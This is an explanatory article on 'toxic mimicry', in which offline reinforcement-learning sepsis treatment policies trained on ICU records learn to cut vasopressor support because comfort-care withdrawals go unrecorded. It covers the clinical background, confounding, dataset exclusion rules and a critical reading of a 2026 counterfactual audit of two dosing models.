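# Toxic mimicry in offline reinforcement learning: how treatment policies copy harmful patterns from clinical records

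## Learning treatment decisions from hospital records

In medicine, offline reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, derives a rule for treating patients from the records of past patients. It involves no new trials, so all its evidence about a drug comes from how clinicians happened to use it. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) coined the term "toxic mimicry" for a failure in which the rule copies a harmful pattern from the records and recommends it as good treatment. In their example, from intensive care, the pattern is stopping life support in patients who are getting worse.

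A hypothetical 58-year-old woman has pneumonia and septic shock. At noon, norepinephrine, a drug that narrows blood vessels, is keeping her blood pressure just above her doctors' target. By four o'clock, the pressure has fallen below the target and her lactate, which rises when tissues are under metabolic stress, has doubled. A clinician trying to keep her alive would increase the dose while looking for the cause. The model advises reducing it, because doctors reduced the dose for some patients in the records with similar numbers. Those patients were dying and their doctors had deliberately stopped treatment, but the model's input doesn't include that decision. Ren and Liao's audit found a milder version of this problem in a real model, which recommended less treatment as they raised the lactate values in its input.

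### Septic shock and its treatment

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the current international guideline, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the circulation also fails. Most work on treatment policies uses the criteria that Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) set out in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*. Under these criteria, a patient in septic shock has, despite adequate fluid, a lactate level above 2 mmol/L and a need for a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more. More than 40% of patients who meet these criteria die in hospital.

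Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over one heartbeat, about 90 mmHg in a healthy adult. The brain and kidneys can keep their own blood flow steady as MAP falls, but only down to a threshold. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* explains that below this threshold, blood flow through the tissues falls with the pressure, which is why treatment sets a minimum MAP. In a trial the guideline describes, aiming well above that minimum did not help. By day 28, 36.6% of patients with a target of 80–85 mmHg had died, compared with 34.0% of those with a target of 65–70, a difference within the range of chance. The higher target also caused more heart rhythm disturbances. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* therefore recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg, and suggest 60–65 for patients aged 65 or older.

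Lactate is a useful but imperfect gauge of severity. Prescott and colleagues note that even a moderate rise, between 2 and 4 mmol/L, is associated with higher mortality. But lactate can also rise while blood pressure is normal, and catecholamines, a class of drugs that includes norepinephrine, can themselves raise it, according to *The Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, a paper on sepsis research priorities. So treatment can change the measurement doctors use to judge how much treatment a patient needs.

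Doctors restore blood pressure mainly with intravenous fluid, which fills the vessels, and vasopressors, which tighten them. The 2026 guideline suggests giving at least 30 mL of salt solution per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.1 litres for a 70 kg person), then norepinephrine if the pressure stays low, and adding vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing. The intensive-care unit in *Vasopressor Dosing Trajectories in Septic Shock According to Initial Antimicrobial Susceptibility*, for example, adds vasopressin when norepinephrine above 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute no longer maintains the pressure. Both treatments can do harm. Too much fluid overloads the body, and *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* list injury to the heart muscle and dead tissue in the limbs among the serious events to weigh against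 a higher pressure target. Lowering a dose is therefore often right for a patient who is recovering.

These guidelines use MAP to set the vasopressor dose. They suggest using repeated lactate measurements to guide resuscitation as a whole, though the evidence for this is of low certainty, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine adds that doctors should not simply keep giving fluid until lactate returns to normal. A rising lactate at a steady pressure is therefore a weaker reason to give more norepinephrine than a falling pressure is. In the example, the woman's pressure has fallen and her lactate has risen, so reducing support makes no sense unless the aim of her care has changed.

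It is still unclear how much fluid and vasopressor to give after the first hours. Under the guideline, doctors may give fluid generously or sparingly after the first 30 mL/kg. CLOVERS, a large randomised trial cited by Prescott and colleagues, found no difference in 90-day mortality between starting vasopressors early and starting them late. Learning the doses from data is attractive because experts disagree, patients differ, and hospitals hold tens of thousands of records of what other doctors did.

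### What a record contains

Most of this research uses MIMIC-III, a public, anonymised database of intensive-care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers more than 60,000 admissions between 2001 and 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Researchers usually divide each stay into four-hour blocks and turn each block into one row of numbers. *Variational Temporal Deconfounder for Individualized Treatment Effect Estimation with Longitudinal Observational Data* gives a typical list: vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation; laboratory values such as creatinine, platelets and lactate; and fixed facts such as age and weight. Two more numbers describe the treatment, which in *The Health Gym* are the total fluid the patient received in the block and the highest vasopressor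 dose.

The row summarises four hours coarsely. If a nurse doubles the norepinephrine at one o'clock and halves it at three, the row shows only the peak dose. Laboratory values arrive every few hours at best, and researchers commonly fill the gaps by carrying the last value forward, as *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* did with hourly blocks, so the lactate in a row may be older than the blood pressure beside it. The table also omits much of what influences a doctor's decisions. Under the 2026 guideline, clinicians should recognise unstable shock by physical examination, from signs such as mottled skin and an ashen look, but the list above includes neither sign. It also doesn't record whether the patient, the family and the doctors still want treatment aimed at survival.

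### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The field's basic terms apply to the woman with pneumonia. Her *state* at four o'clock is the row of numbers for that block (44 of them in Ren and Liao's data). The *action* is the pair of fluid and vasopressor doses. Many studies sort each dose into five classes, which gives 25 possible actions; Ren and Liao let both doses vary continuously. The *reward* is a number that scores how things went. One common scheme, which *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes, gives no reward until the end of the stay, then a positive one if the patient survived. Her *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from the first block to the last. A *policy* is a rule that maps what is known of a patient to a treatment. In this sense, the clinicians in Boston also had a policy, which was whatever unwritten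 tendency produced the doses in the records.

The aim is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward in the first block, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. With Ren and Liao's γ of 0.99, a reward twelve blocks (two days) away keeps about 89% of its value. Under the survival scheme, the only reward comes late, so the learning method has to work out which of the many earlier doses deserve credit for it.

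A program that learns a game by trial and error plays badly for thousands of rounds and improves from its mistakes. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) note in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that treatment alternatives cannot be tried out on patients for safety reasons. The method is called "offline" because it learns only from a fixed set of trajectories.

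Hospital records contain the outcome of the dose a clinician chose, but not the outcome another dose would have had. Where clinicians very rarely gave a certain dose, the estimate of its benefit is very unreliable, and a method that searches for the highest estimate tends to choose doses whose benefit is overestimated by chance. The recorded decisions also vary in quality. Nambiar and colleagues argue that poor choices can outnumber good ones, for reasons that include lack of time, limited experience, patients' preferences and uncertainty about the best treatment.

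### Copying clinicians or seeking better outcomes

Imitation learning, also known as behaviour cloning, is a simpler way to use the same data. It trains a model to predict the dose that the recorded clinician gave, by minimizing the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual doses. Suppose ten patients arrive at nearly the same state, and clinicians set norepinephrine to 0.3 for seven of them and stop it for three. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.21, a dose that no clinician gave. The three decisions to stop lower the prediction by 30%, but the calculation does not include why those clinicians stopped the drug or what happened to their patients.

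Unlike pure imitation, reinforcement learning takes patients' outcomes into account. A typical method estimates the total future reward (the "Q-value") of each possible action in each state, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. If the three patients whose drug was stopped all died, stopping the drug gets a low estimate. In principle, this helps the policy avoid copying bad examples.

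In practice the two approaches overlap, and policies differ in how much they copy clinicians. Because estimates for rare doses are unreliable, most offline methods keep the new policy close to the clinicians' own. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual ways of doing this. One adds behaviour cloning to a reinforcement-learning method by including the squared difference between the policy's action and the clinician's in the training loss.

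The Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, lies close to the imitation end. A transformer is a neural network for sequences, the same kind that underlies language models. This one reads a trajectory as a sequence with three entries per time step: the return still to come, the state and the action. The return still to come at step *t* is the sum of all rewards from *t* to the end of the trajectory. From everything up to the current state, the network predicts the next action:

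$$(R_1,s_1,a_1,\ \dots,\ R_{t-1},s_{t-1},a_{t-1},\ R_t,s_t)\ \longrightarrow\ \hat a_t$$

During training, the true return is known because each record has already ended. At the bedside, the outcome is unknown, so the user enters a desired return. Under the survival scheme, entering a high value amounts to asking for the doses that clinicians gave to patients who lived. The model is still predicting what clinicians did, but for a chosen kind of record. MedDT, the version that Ren and Liao audited, is trained to minimize the mean squared error between predicted and recorded doses, and no part of it estimates whether a different dose would have worked better. The outcome reaches the model only through the return in its input. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) had proposed a framework of this type for sepsis before their audit.

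### Why treatment can look harmful

Methods that do weigh outcomes face a difficulty of their own. Sicker patients get more treatment, and sicker patients die more often, so a plain count shows treatment and death going together. Invented figures for 200 patients make the effect visible. Here the vasopressor lowers the risk of death in mild and in severe illness alike:

| | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without vasopressor |
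|---|---|---|
| Milder illness | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Severe illness | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| All patients | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The bottom row alone makes the drug appear to double mortality. Severity is a *confounder*, meaning that it influences both the treatment and the outcome and so creates a link between them that the drug did not cause. In real intensive care, dose and severity are so closely linked that doctors use the dose as a measure of illness. The organ-failure score that Singer and colleagues adopted assigns one point for low blood pressure without drugs, three for norepinephrine at up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and four for a higher dose.

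Real data are harder to interpret than the table. Prescott and colleagues cite an observational study of 612 American hospitals in which sepsis patients who received a moderate volume of fluid, around 4 litres, died less often than those who received about 1.6 litres or about 6.1. These figures could mean that 6 litres is too much, or that the patients who received that much were the ones whose blood pressure would not rise.

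When the data include severity, an analyst can compare patients who were about equally sick, as in each row of the table. A *hidden confounder* is one that is missing from the model's inputs, so sorting patients by the recorded values does not remove its effect. One example is an unrecorded switch to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering and no longer to prolong survival. Sicker patients usually get more of the drug, but after this switch some of the sickest get less of it and then die.

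### Where the term comes from

Hangqi Ren of Vanderbilt University and Junyi Liao of Duke University coined "toxic mimicry" in a preprint of August 2026. They define it as a failure in which models learn harmful clinical patterns as if they were optimal strategies, and so recommend less support when guidelines call for more. "Toxic" refers to the pattern's effect on later patients, though stopping support may well have been the right decision for the dying patients in the records.

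Ren and Liao trace the idea to "causal confusion", an older term from imitation learning for policies that rely on things that merely accompany an expert's choices and then fail when conditions change. They add a medical case with an identified source of the confusion, and tests designed to expose it. New tests were needed because the faulty model had scored better on the usual measures, prediction error and an estimate of the policy's value. The term "toxic mimicry" is new, and the evidence for the effect so far comes from this one study, which compared two models on records from a single medical centre.

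## How comfort care enters the records and reverses the apparent dosing rule

*Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) covers 9,083 intensive-care stays from July 2019 to December 2020 at the Boston hospital that supplies the MIMIC databases. Of the 1,259 patients who died, 70% had an order for comfort measures only, which means that their care no longer aimed to prolong life. These stays are more recent than those in MIMIC-III and include the first months of Covid-19, so the figure is only a rough guide to the older records. But if practice was at all similar, the last hours of many MIMIC-III stays contain doses that doctors did not choose with survival in mind.

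### How doctors withdraw treatment

Doctors are usually the first to suggest comfort care. They may recommend it when further invasive treatment is unlikely to work or to return the patient to a normal life (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2018, *Racial Disparities and Mistrust in End-of-Life Care*). The patient, or a relative acting for them, can agree or insist that treatment continue.

A doctor then records the outcome as a *code status*. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments*, which uses records from Stanford's hospital, describes four options there. "Full code", the default, sets no limits on resuscitation. "Partial code" rules out particular measures, such as putting the patient on a ventilator. "Do not resuscitate" (DNR) applies only if the heart and breathing stop, so a patient with this order may still receive rising doses of norepinephrine. The last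 option is "comfort care".

Doctors base the recommendation to withdraw treatment on much more than blood pressure and lactate. In *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment*, 46 of 162 patients met the intensive-care doctors' criteria for withdrawal. These patients were on average about 12 years older than the others and had worse severity scores, but the doctors' main reasons were that treatment was futile or that the patient's future quality of life would be too poor. Of the 46, 21 left intensive care alive, with severe disabilities. Two patients with the same vital signs can therefore face different decisions, because doctors also consider the quality of life each would have afterward.

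Withdrawing treatment is often right for the patient. Boag and colleagues point out that aggressive treatment at the end of life can make the final moments painful without improving the outcome. A model does harm when it applies the same dose to someone like the woman with pneumonia, who wants treatment and could benefit from it.

In comfort care, staff may stop the ventilator, the vasopressor or both, and give opioids and sedatives to relieve distress. Death often follows quickly. *Palliative extubation in intensive care units*, a review of research on taking dying patients off ventilators, includes an American study in which most of the 330 patients died within a day of coming off the ventilator. In a Dutch study of 80 patients in the same review, stopping ventilation and vasoactive drugs (those that act on the heart or blood vessels) together shortened the time to death.

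Suppose that the woman had been much sicker, with advanced cancer as well, and that she and her family had chosen comfort care. At noon she is on norepinephrine at 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A blood test at two o'clock gives a lactate of 8 mmol/L, her doctors stop the norepinephrine at three, and she dies at nine. Her last three rows in the data would look like this:

| Block | Lactate in the row | Highest norepinephrine dose |
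|---|---|---|
| Noon to 4 p.m. | 8 | 0.30 |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | 8 (carried forward) | 0 |
| 8 p.m. to midnight | 8 (carried forward) | 0 |

Clinicians are unlikely to draw more blood from a patient in comfort care, so the last lactate value stays in the data. In his doctoral thesis on the AI Clinician dosing model, *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, Komorowski (2019) carried values forward for 2 to 24 hours, depending on the measurement. Two of the three rows then pair a very high lactate with no vasopressor, and nothing in them indicates why. If she had died at half past three, the data would contain only the row with the full dose and would not show the withdrawal.

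Comfort care doesn't always bring the recorded vasopressor dose to zero. Siddiqui and colleagues found that 52% of the patients who died were on a vasopressor at the time of death. Since 70% had a comfort-only order, at least 22% must have had both. Some of that overlap may be clerical, because the researchers relied on electronic entries that were still active at death. But some patients probably did stay on their infusion until they died, perhaps at a dose that nobody intended to raise again.

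### How the average falls while treated patients get more

A model that predicts doses from the recorded values doesn't need to see a majority of such patients to learn the wrong pattern. In the invented figures below, doctors give every fully treated patient a higher dose when lactate is severe than when it is moderate:

| | Fully treated | Comfort care | Average dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate lactate | 95 patients at 0.20 | 5 patients at 0 | 0.19 |
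| Severe lactate | 60 patients at 0.30 | 40 patients at 0 | 0.18 |

As lactate rises, the dose for fully treated patients increases from 0.20 to 0.30, but the average over all patients falls from 0.19 to 0.18 because many more of the severe patients are in comfort care. The same kind of reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, made the vasopressor look harmful in the earlier table of deaths. A model that minimizes squared error with lactate as its only input predicts these averages, so its recommended dose would fall as lactate rises, although no doctor in the data treated anyone that way.

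If *p* is the share of patients in comfort care and *d* the dose for those under full treatment, the average is

$$\bar a=(1-p)\,d$$

With *d* at 0.30 for severe lactate, the average drops below 0.19 only when *p* exceeds about 37%, but a smaller share still lowers the recommended dose. If 20 of the 100 severe patients were in comfort care, the average would be 0.24. The recommended dose would then rise with lactate, as it should, but would be a fifth too low for every severe patient whose doctors were trying to save them. Checking only whether the dose rises with lactate would not detect this error.

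The 37% threshold is hard to reach because a model learns from rows, not patients. Siddiqui and colleagues report a median of 7.9 hours between a DNR decision and death for White patients and 10.3 hours for Black patients. That is enough time for two or three four-hour rows, while a whole trajectory can have as many as twenty. If each of the 100 severe patients first contributes ten rows at 0.30, and the 40 who move to comfort care then add two rows each at zero, only 80 of the 1,080 rows are zeros. The average would be 0.28, so the trend would not reverse.

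The apparent dosing rule reverses only if the zero doses are concentrated in one part of the data, for example at lactate values so high that few patients reach them except in their last hours. Carrying the last lactate measurement forward would help concentrate the zeros there. Ren and Liao write that severely elevated lactate frequently coincides with palliative care and dose reduction in the training data, but they give no count of the rows involved. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect in MIMIC-III is an open question.

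### How much practice varies

Ren and Liao cite a 2015 systematic review by Mark and colleagues, in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84% worldwide. *Palliative extubation in intensive care units* includes a later review of 99 studies that also found great variability and attributed it to a lack of robust evidence. The Boston figure of 70% would be near the top of the 0% to 84% range, though a comfort-only order is not quite the same as stopping life support.

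Variation on this scale could change what a model learns even where doctors agree completely about dosing. If half of the 100 invented severe patients die, their average dose is 0.30 in a hospital where no death follows withdrawal. In a hospital where 84% of deaths follow withdrawal, 42 of the 100 have a dose of zero and the average is 0.17. At 70%, the average is 0.195, just above the 0.19 for patients with moderate lactate. The fully treated patients get 0.30 in all three hospitals.

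A policy trained on one hospital's records learns some of that hospital's end-of-life customs, and may apply them in a hospital with different ones. Researchers can't measure how much this matters using MIMIC-III and its successor MIMIC-IV, because both datasets come from the same medical centre.

### Whether some groups would bear more of the harm

Decisions at the end of life also differ between groups of patients within one hospital. Ren and Liao suggest that toxic mimicry could therefore deepen existing inequalities, because a model that copies moves to comfort care would undertreat underserved populations most if those moves are more frequent among them. However, the evidence from the hospital that supplied their data tends to suggest that such moves are less frequent in these populations.

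Among patients who died, Siddiqui and colleagues found comfort-only orders for 74% of White patients and 66% of Black patients. After they adjusted for age and severity of illness, the odds of having such an order were 0.89 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10), so the difference could be due to chance. Race was unrecorded for more than a fifth of those who died, which is enough to shift the comparison in either direction.

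Boag and colleagues studied about 11,000 stays in MIMIC-III that ended in death or in discharge to a hospice or skilled nursing facility. The median Black patient spent 832 minutes (almost 14 hours) longer on a ventilator than the median White patient. The gap for vasopressors was 200 minutes, which could be due to chance. The researchers interpreted the longer treatment as reluctance to move to palliative care, in line with earlier research in which minority patients received more intensive treatment at the end of life and used hospices less. The sample is imperfect for studying end-of-life care, since more than half of these patients went to a nursing facility and many of them were presumably not dying. Black patients were also somewhat more likely to have public insurance (87% versus 84%), so part of the difference may reflect income.

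Boag and colleagues suspected that mistrust caused the gap. They trained a model on charted items such as agitation, pain and the use of restraints to predict whether a patient's notes mentioned noncompliance, and used its output as a mistrust score. The gap in vasopressor time between the patients scored as most mistrustful and the rest was 650 minutes, more than three times the gap by race. That fits their explanation, but long spells on a ventilator also often lead to agitation and restraints, so the score may partly measure the treatment it is supposed to explain.

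Black patients could still bear more of the harm, by a different route from the one Ren and Liao propose. The AI Clinician's inputs include age and sex but not race, and Ren and Liao say their data pipeline follows the same work. A model without race among its inputs learns one dose for all patients with similar values for its inputs. Imagine two groups of 100 severe patients, with 45 in comfort care in the first group and 35 in the second. The average dose across both groups is 0.18, and the model recommends it for all 200 patients. That dose is 40% too low for the patients not in comfort care, who number 55 in the first group and 65 in the second. The error would therefore affect more people in the group more likely to want treatment to continue. The Boston figures suggest these would more often be Black patients, though the difference is small and may not be real.

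### Whether the records contain the decision

According to Ren and Liao, the historical data have "no goal-of-care labels" to distinguish palliative withdrawal from treatment. The databases do have such labels, but the table of numbers that their models receive leaves them out.

ReprodICU's *Code Status*, a guide to finding the same information in several public intensive-care databases, lists code status among the charted observations in both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The entries are timestamped, and their possible values include full code, do not resuscitate, do not intubate and comfort measures only. Boag and colleagues used these entries to train a model to predict whether a patient in MIMIC-III had full code or some limitation. *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* collected the dates and times of code status changes in MIMIC-IV for patients with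 bleeding around the brain from a burst artery.

It is less clear how completely staff filled in the field. ReprodICU's guide gives the location of the entries but not the number of stays that have one. In the study of brain bleeding, two researchers also went through the records themselves, searching for terms such as "code status" and "DNR" to avoid missing a change. Komorowski considered using code status for the AI Clinician but chose an indirect rule, which he found more reliable after examining individual patients' records. He gives no figures for that comparison. A missing entry is also ambiguous because full code is the usual default.

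Researchers could use even an incomplete field to end each trajectory at the first comfort-only entry, retrain the model, and check whether the recommended dose still falls as lactate rises. If the fall disappeared, Ren and Liao's explanation would gain considerable support. If it persisted, something else would have to explain at least part of it. DNR orders would need separate handling because many patients with one still receive full treatment. The time on an order may also be later than the change in care, since doctors can stop raising a dose while they are still talking to the family.

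### The AI Clinician's exclusion rule

Komorowski's alternative was to infer withdrawal from the pattern of treatment and death. He wanted these patients out of the data because their doctors were no longer trying to optimize survival, and their doses would have led to "spurious actions" in the learned policy. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and describe the rule. It drops a patient who meets all three of these conditions:

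- the patient died within 24 hours of the end of data collection;
- the patient had received a vasopressor at some point;
- the vasopressor had stopped by the end of data collection.

In the code, data collection runs until 52 hours after the onset of sepsis at the latest. The hypothetical patients below all have a window that ends at hour 52:

| Patient | Treatment limited on purpose? | Result of the rule |
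|---|---|---|
| Doctors stop norepinephrine at hour 45 for comfort care; death at hour 60 | Yes | Dropped |
| Doctors stop norepinephrine at hour 45 for comfort care; death at hour 80 | Yes | Kept, because death came too late |
| Family and doctors decide against starting any vasopressor; death at hour 60 | Yes | Kept, because there was no vasopressor to stop |
| Doctors leave the dose where it is and don't raise it again; death at hour 60 | Yes | Kept, because the drug was still running |
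| Patient recovers and comes off norepinephrine at hour 40; unexpected fatal bleed at hour 60 | No | Dropped |

Patients who never start a vasopressor matter more than the rule's wording might suggest, because as they die their blood pressure falls, their lactate rises and their recorded dose stays at zero, which is the pattern the rule is meant to remove. Patients whose infusion continues unchanged are probably common as well, since many patients in Boston had both a comfort-only order and a vasopressor at death. Komorowski concedes that his definition is likely to misclassify some patients.

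Wrongly dropping patients who were still under full treatment introduces a different bias, because the rule selects patients partly by their outcome. Suppose 100 patients are off norepinephrine when the window closes. Over the next day, 90 survive, 6 die in comfort care and 4 die while their doctors are still trying to save them. The rule drops all ten who died. The data then contain 90 patients who stopped the drug and no early deaths, although 4 of the 94 patients under full treatment died. A method that learns from outcomes would therefore overestimate how safe it is to stop. An imitation model doesn't estimate outcomes, so it avoids this error, but it also loses those patients' records.

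The rule also loses useful data when it works as intended, because it removes the whole stay, including the hours or days in which doctors were raising the dose to save the patient's life. Komorowski notes that treatment withdrawal often involves severely ill patients on high doses, so the records from before the decision to withdraw are some of the few that show how to treat the sickest people. Cutting the trajectory at that decision would keep them, but that requires knowing when the decision was made, which again depends on code status.

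One of the patients whose notes Ji and colleagues read shows a further difficulty. He had collapsed with pneumonia and a large lung tumour. His doctors began to reduce his vasopressors 44 hours into the trajectory. Twelve days after the trajectory ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The rule correctly keeps him, because his recorded doses were part of an attempt to save him. But the AI Clinician gives each stay a reward of plus 100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and minus 100 if not, so the learning method counts his death against the doses of those first days. No rule that drops patients by their vasopressor history would fix that. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reward may be wrongly specified in cases like his, because the clinicians may already be working towards comfort while the model still optimizes for survival.

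### What newer datasets do

*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) provides a ready-made dataset of 35,239 sepsis stays from MIMIC-IV. It excludes patients who died shortly after admission to intensive care, as possible cases of treatment withdrawal. This rule is simpler than Komorowski's but a poorer proxy for withdrawal, because it ignores whether anyone stopped a treatment. It would keep a patient who moves to comfort care on the third day, along with her zero doses, and exclude one who dies within hours of arrival while still receiving every treatment.

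Many other studies reuse earlier code and, with it, the earlier exclusions. Spear, Pope and Sebire (2022), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, describe a line of sepsis research that has consistently used the same data and set-up, excluding palliative patients. They copied their own preprocessing from another project. Ren and Liao also started from Komorowski's pipeline, so it is important to know whether they kept his exclusion.

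Spear and colleagues then tested whether the recorded variables account for the doses patients received. If they do, weighting each patient by how likely their treatment was should make the groups on different doses look alike. The results could mean that the studies suffer from hidden confounding or a badly specified model, or that the test is too noisy to judge treatments that unfold over many steps. So even after the usual exclusion, they could not assume the data were free of hidden confounding.

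## The 2026 sepsis audit that named toxic mimicry

The main evidence for toxic mimicry is an experiment in which Ren and Liao changed the lactate values in patients' records and measured how a trained model's doses responded. This experiment belongs to a set of tests they call the Counterfactual Clinical Audit. Another test adds noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and another lowers the blood pressure. MedDT, the Decision Transformer they audited, failed every test by their criteria, although it had a lower prediction error and a slightly higher estimated value than the model it was compared with.

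### The data and the two models

The records come from adults in MIMIC-III who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Ren and Liao used 70% of the patients for training, 15% for choosing the best version of each model and 15% for testing. They converted the 44 state variables to z-scores, the number of standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. Each model takes in 24 hours of a patient's stay, divided into six four-hour blocks, and outputs recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor.

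The comparison model, HCT-RL (short for Historical Causal Transformer), receives only the states, while MedDT also receives past doses and returns. HCT-RL's training combines imitation with a learned estimate of outcomes. Because the models differ in both inputs and training, readers can't tell from a gap in their results which difference caused it.

Training involves random choices, so Ren and Liao trained each model five times with different random seeds. They report the average over the five seeds for the creatinine test, but for lactate and blood pressure they report results only from the seed with the lowest prediction error on the validation patients.

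### Noise in creatinine

For each test patient, Ren and Liao added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to creatinine in every block and left the rest of the record alone. A model's sensitivity is the average distance between its doses before and after:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(\tilde s)\rVert_2\right]$$

Here *s* is the recorded history, *s̃* is the same history with noise added, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the two doses. If the noise raises the fluid dose by 0.03 and lowers the vasopressor dose by 0.04, the distance is 0.05.

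Ren and Liao chose creatinine because they regard it as irrelevant to supporting the circulation, so a sound policy should score close to zero. The averages were 0.060 for MedDT and 0.032 for HCT-RL, a ratio of 1.9, but the ratio is 2.8 in the single seed they plot.

A low score isn't always a good sign, because a policy that gave every patient the same dose would score a perfect zero. Creatinine is also somewhat relevant to the fluid dose, since failing kidneys clear fluid poorly. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (De Pascale, Cutuli et al., 2026), a review of early sepsis treatment, advises particular care with fluid in patients on dialysis.

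Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's higher sensitivity to its use of past doses. But the noise leaves those doses unchanged, so a model that only repeated the last dose would not respond to the noise. MedDT must have been using creatinine, perhaps because it fitted the training data more closely in every respect.

### Raising lactate

In the lactate test, Ren and Liao replaced a patient's lactate in all six blocks with one fixed value ℓ and kept everything else as recorded. They repeated this for 15 evenly spaced values, from two standard deviations below the average to five above it. At each value they averaged the size of the recommended treatment over all test patients:

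$$\bar A(\ell)=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi(\tilde s^{(\ell)})\rVert_2\right]$$

HCT-RL's treatment rose at every step and ended about 10% above its starting level. MedDT's fell to about 15% below its starting level at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the extreme values.

To summarise each curve in one number, Ren and Liao ranked the 15 lactate levels and the 15 treatment averages and calculated the Spearman correlation between the ranks:

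$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of levels and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks at level *i*. A curve that always rises scores +1 and one that always falls scores −1. Ren and Liao count any negative value as toxic mimicry. HCT-RL scored +1.00 and MedDT scored −0.67.

Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, so a policy that raised treatment by a thousandth of a percent at each step would also score +1.00. The score can also be negative when treatment rises over much of the range. If there were only five levels, with treatment at 100, 92, 85, 88 and 90, the correlation would be −0.6, close to MedDT's, even though treatment rises throughout the upper half of the range.

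The partial recovery at the highest lactate levels fits poorly with Ren and Liao's explanation. If unrecorded comfort care lowers the doses, it should lower them most at levels that few patients reach except in their last hours, but MedDT's treatment was rising again there. However, very high values are rare in the records, so the model had little to learn from in that range and its output may be unreliable.

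### Lowering blood pressure

In the remaining test, Ren and Liao lowered MAP in ten steps, from one standard deviation above the average to two below, under two scenarios. In one, only the pressure changes. In the other, heart rate and lactate climb at the same time, from half a standard deviation below the average to two above, as they might in a patient whose circulation is collapsing. Ren and Liao fitted a straight line to the average vasopressor dose in each scenario and compared the slopes:

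$$\Delta=|\beta_{\text{combined}}|-|\beta_{\text{pressure alone}}|$$

They expect a positive difference, because a patient who is deteriorating in several ways should get a faster increase. HCT-RL's difference was positive, and MedDT's was about zero.

Ren and Liao don't report the slopes themselves, which would show how much each model raises the vasopressor as the pressure falls. The absolute-value bars in the formula also discard the direction of the slope, so a policy that cut the dose as pressure fell, and cut it faster in the combined scenario, would pass. Their plots of the actual doses would show this problem, but the score alone would not.

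Ren and Liao also plot the difference in dose between the scenarios at each pressure. HCT-RL's dose was consistently higher in the combined scenario, even though that scenario starts with heart rate and lactate below average. HCT-RL was apparently giving extra vasopressor to patients who showed less strain than usual. This isn't necessarily a fault, since averages over many different patients can behave in unexpected ways, but it suggests that HCT-RL's higher doses were not purely a response to signs of collapse.

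The results for both databases are as follows. Ren and Liao ran the same trained models on MIMIC-IV without retraining them.

| Test | MedDT, MIMIC-III | HCT-RL, MIMIC-III | MedDT, MIMIC-IV | HCT-RL, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine: average sensitivity (five seeds) | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Lactate: rank correlation (one seed) | −0.67 | +1.00 | Not reported | Not reported |
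| Blood pressure: difference in slope (one seed) | About 0 | Positive | Negative | Positive |

### Whether the vasopressor dose fell

Ren and Liao write in their abstract that MedDT reduces the vasopressor dose as lactate rises. The lactate test did not measure that, because it combines fluid and vasopressor into a single number, which can fall while the vasopressor dose rises. Suppose a model recommends 1.0 units of fluid and 0.5 of vasopressor at low lactate, and 0.8 of fluid and 0.6 of vasopressor at high lactate. The combined size drops from 1.12 to 1.00, or 11%, although the vasopressor dose has risen by a fifth. How much each drug contributes depends on how Ren and Liao scaled the doses, which they don't explain.

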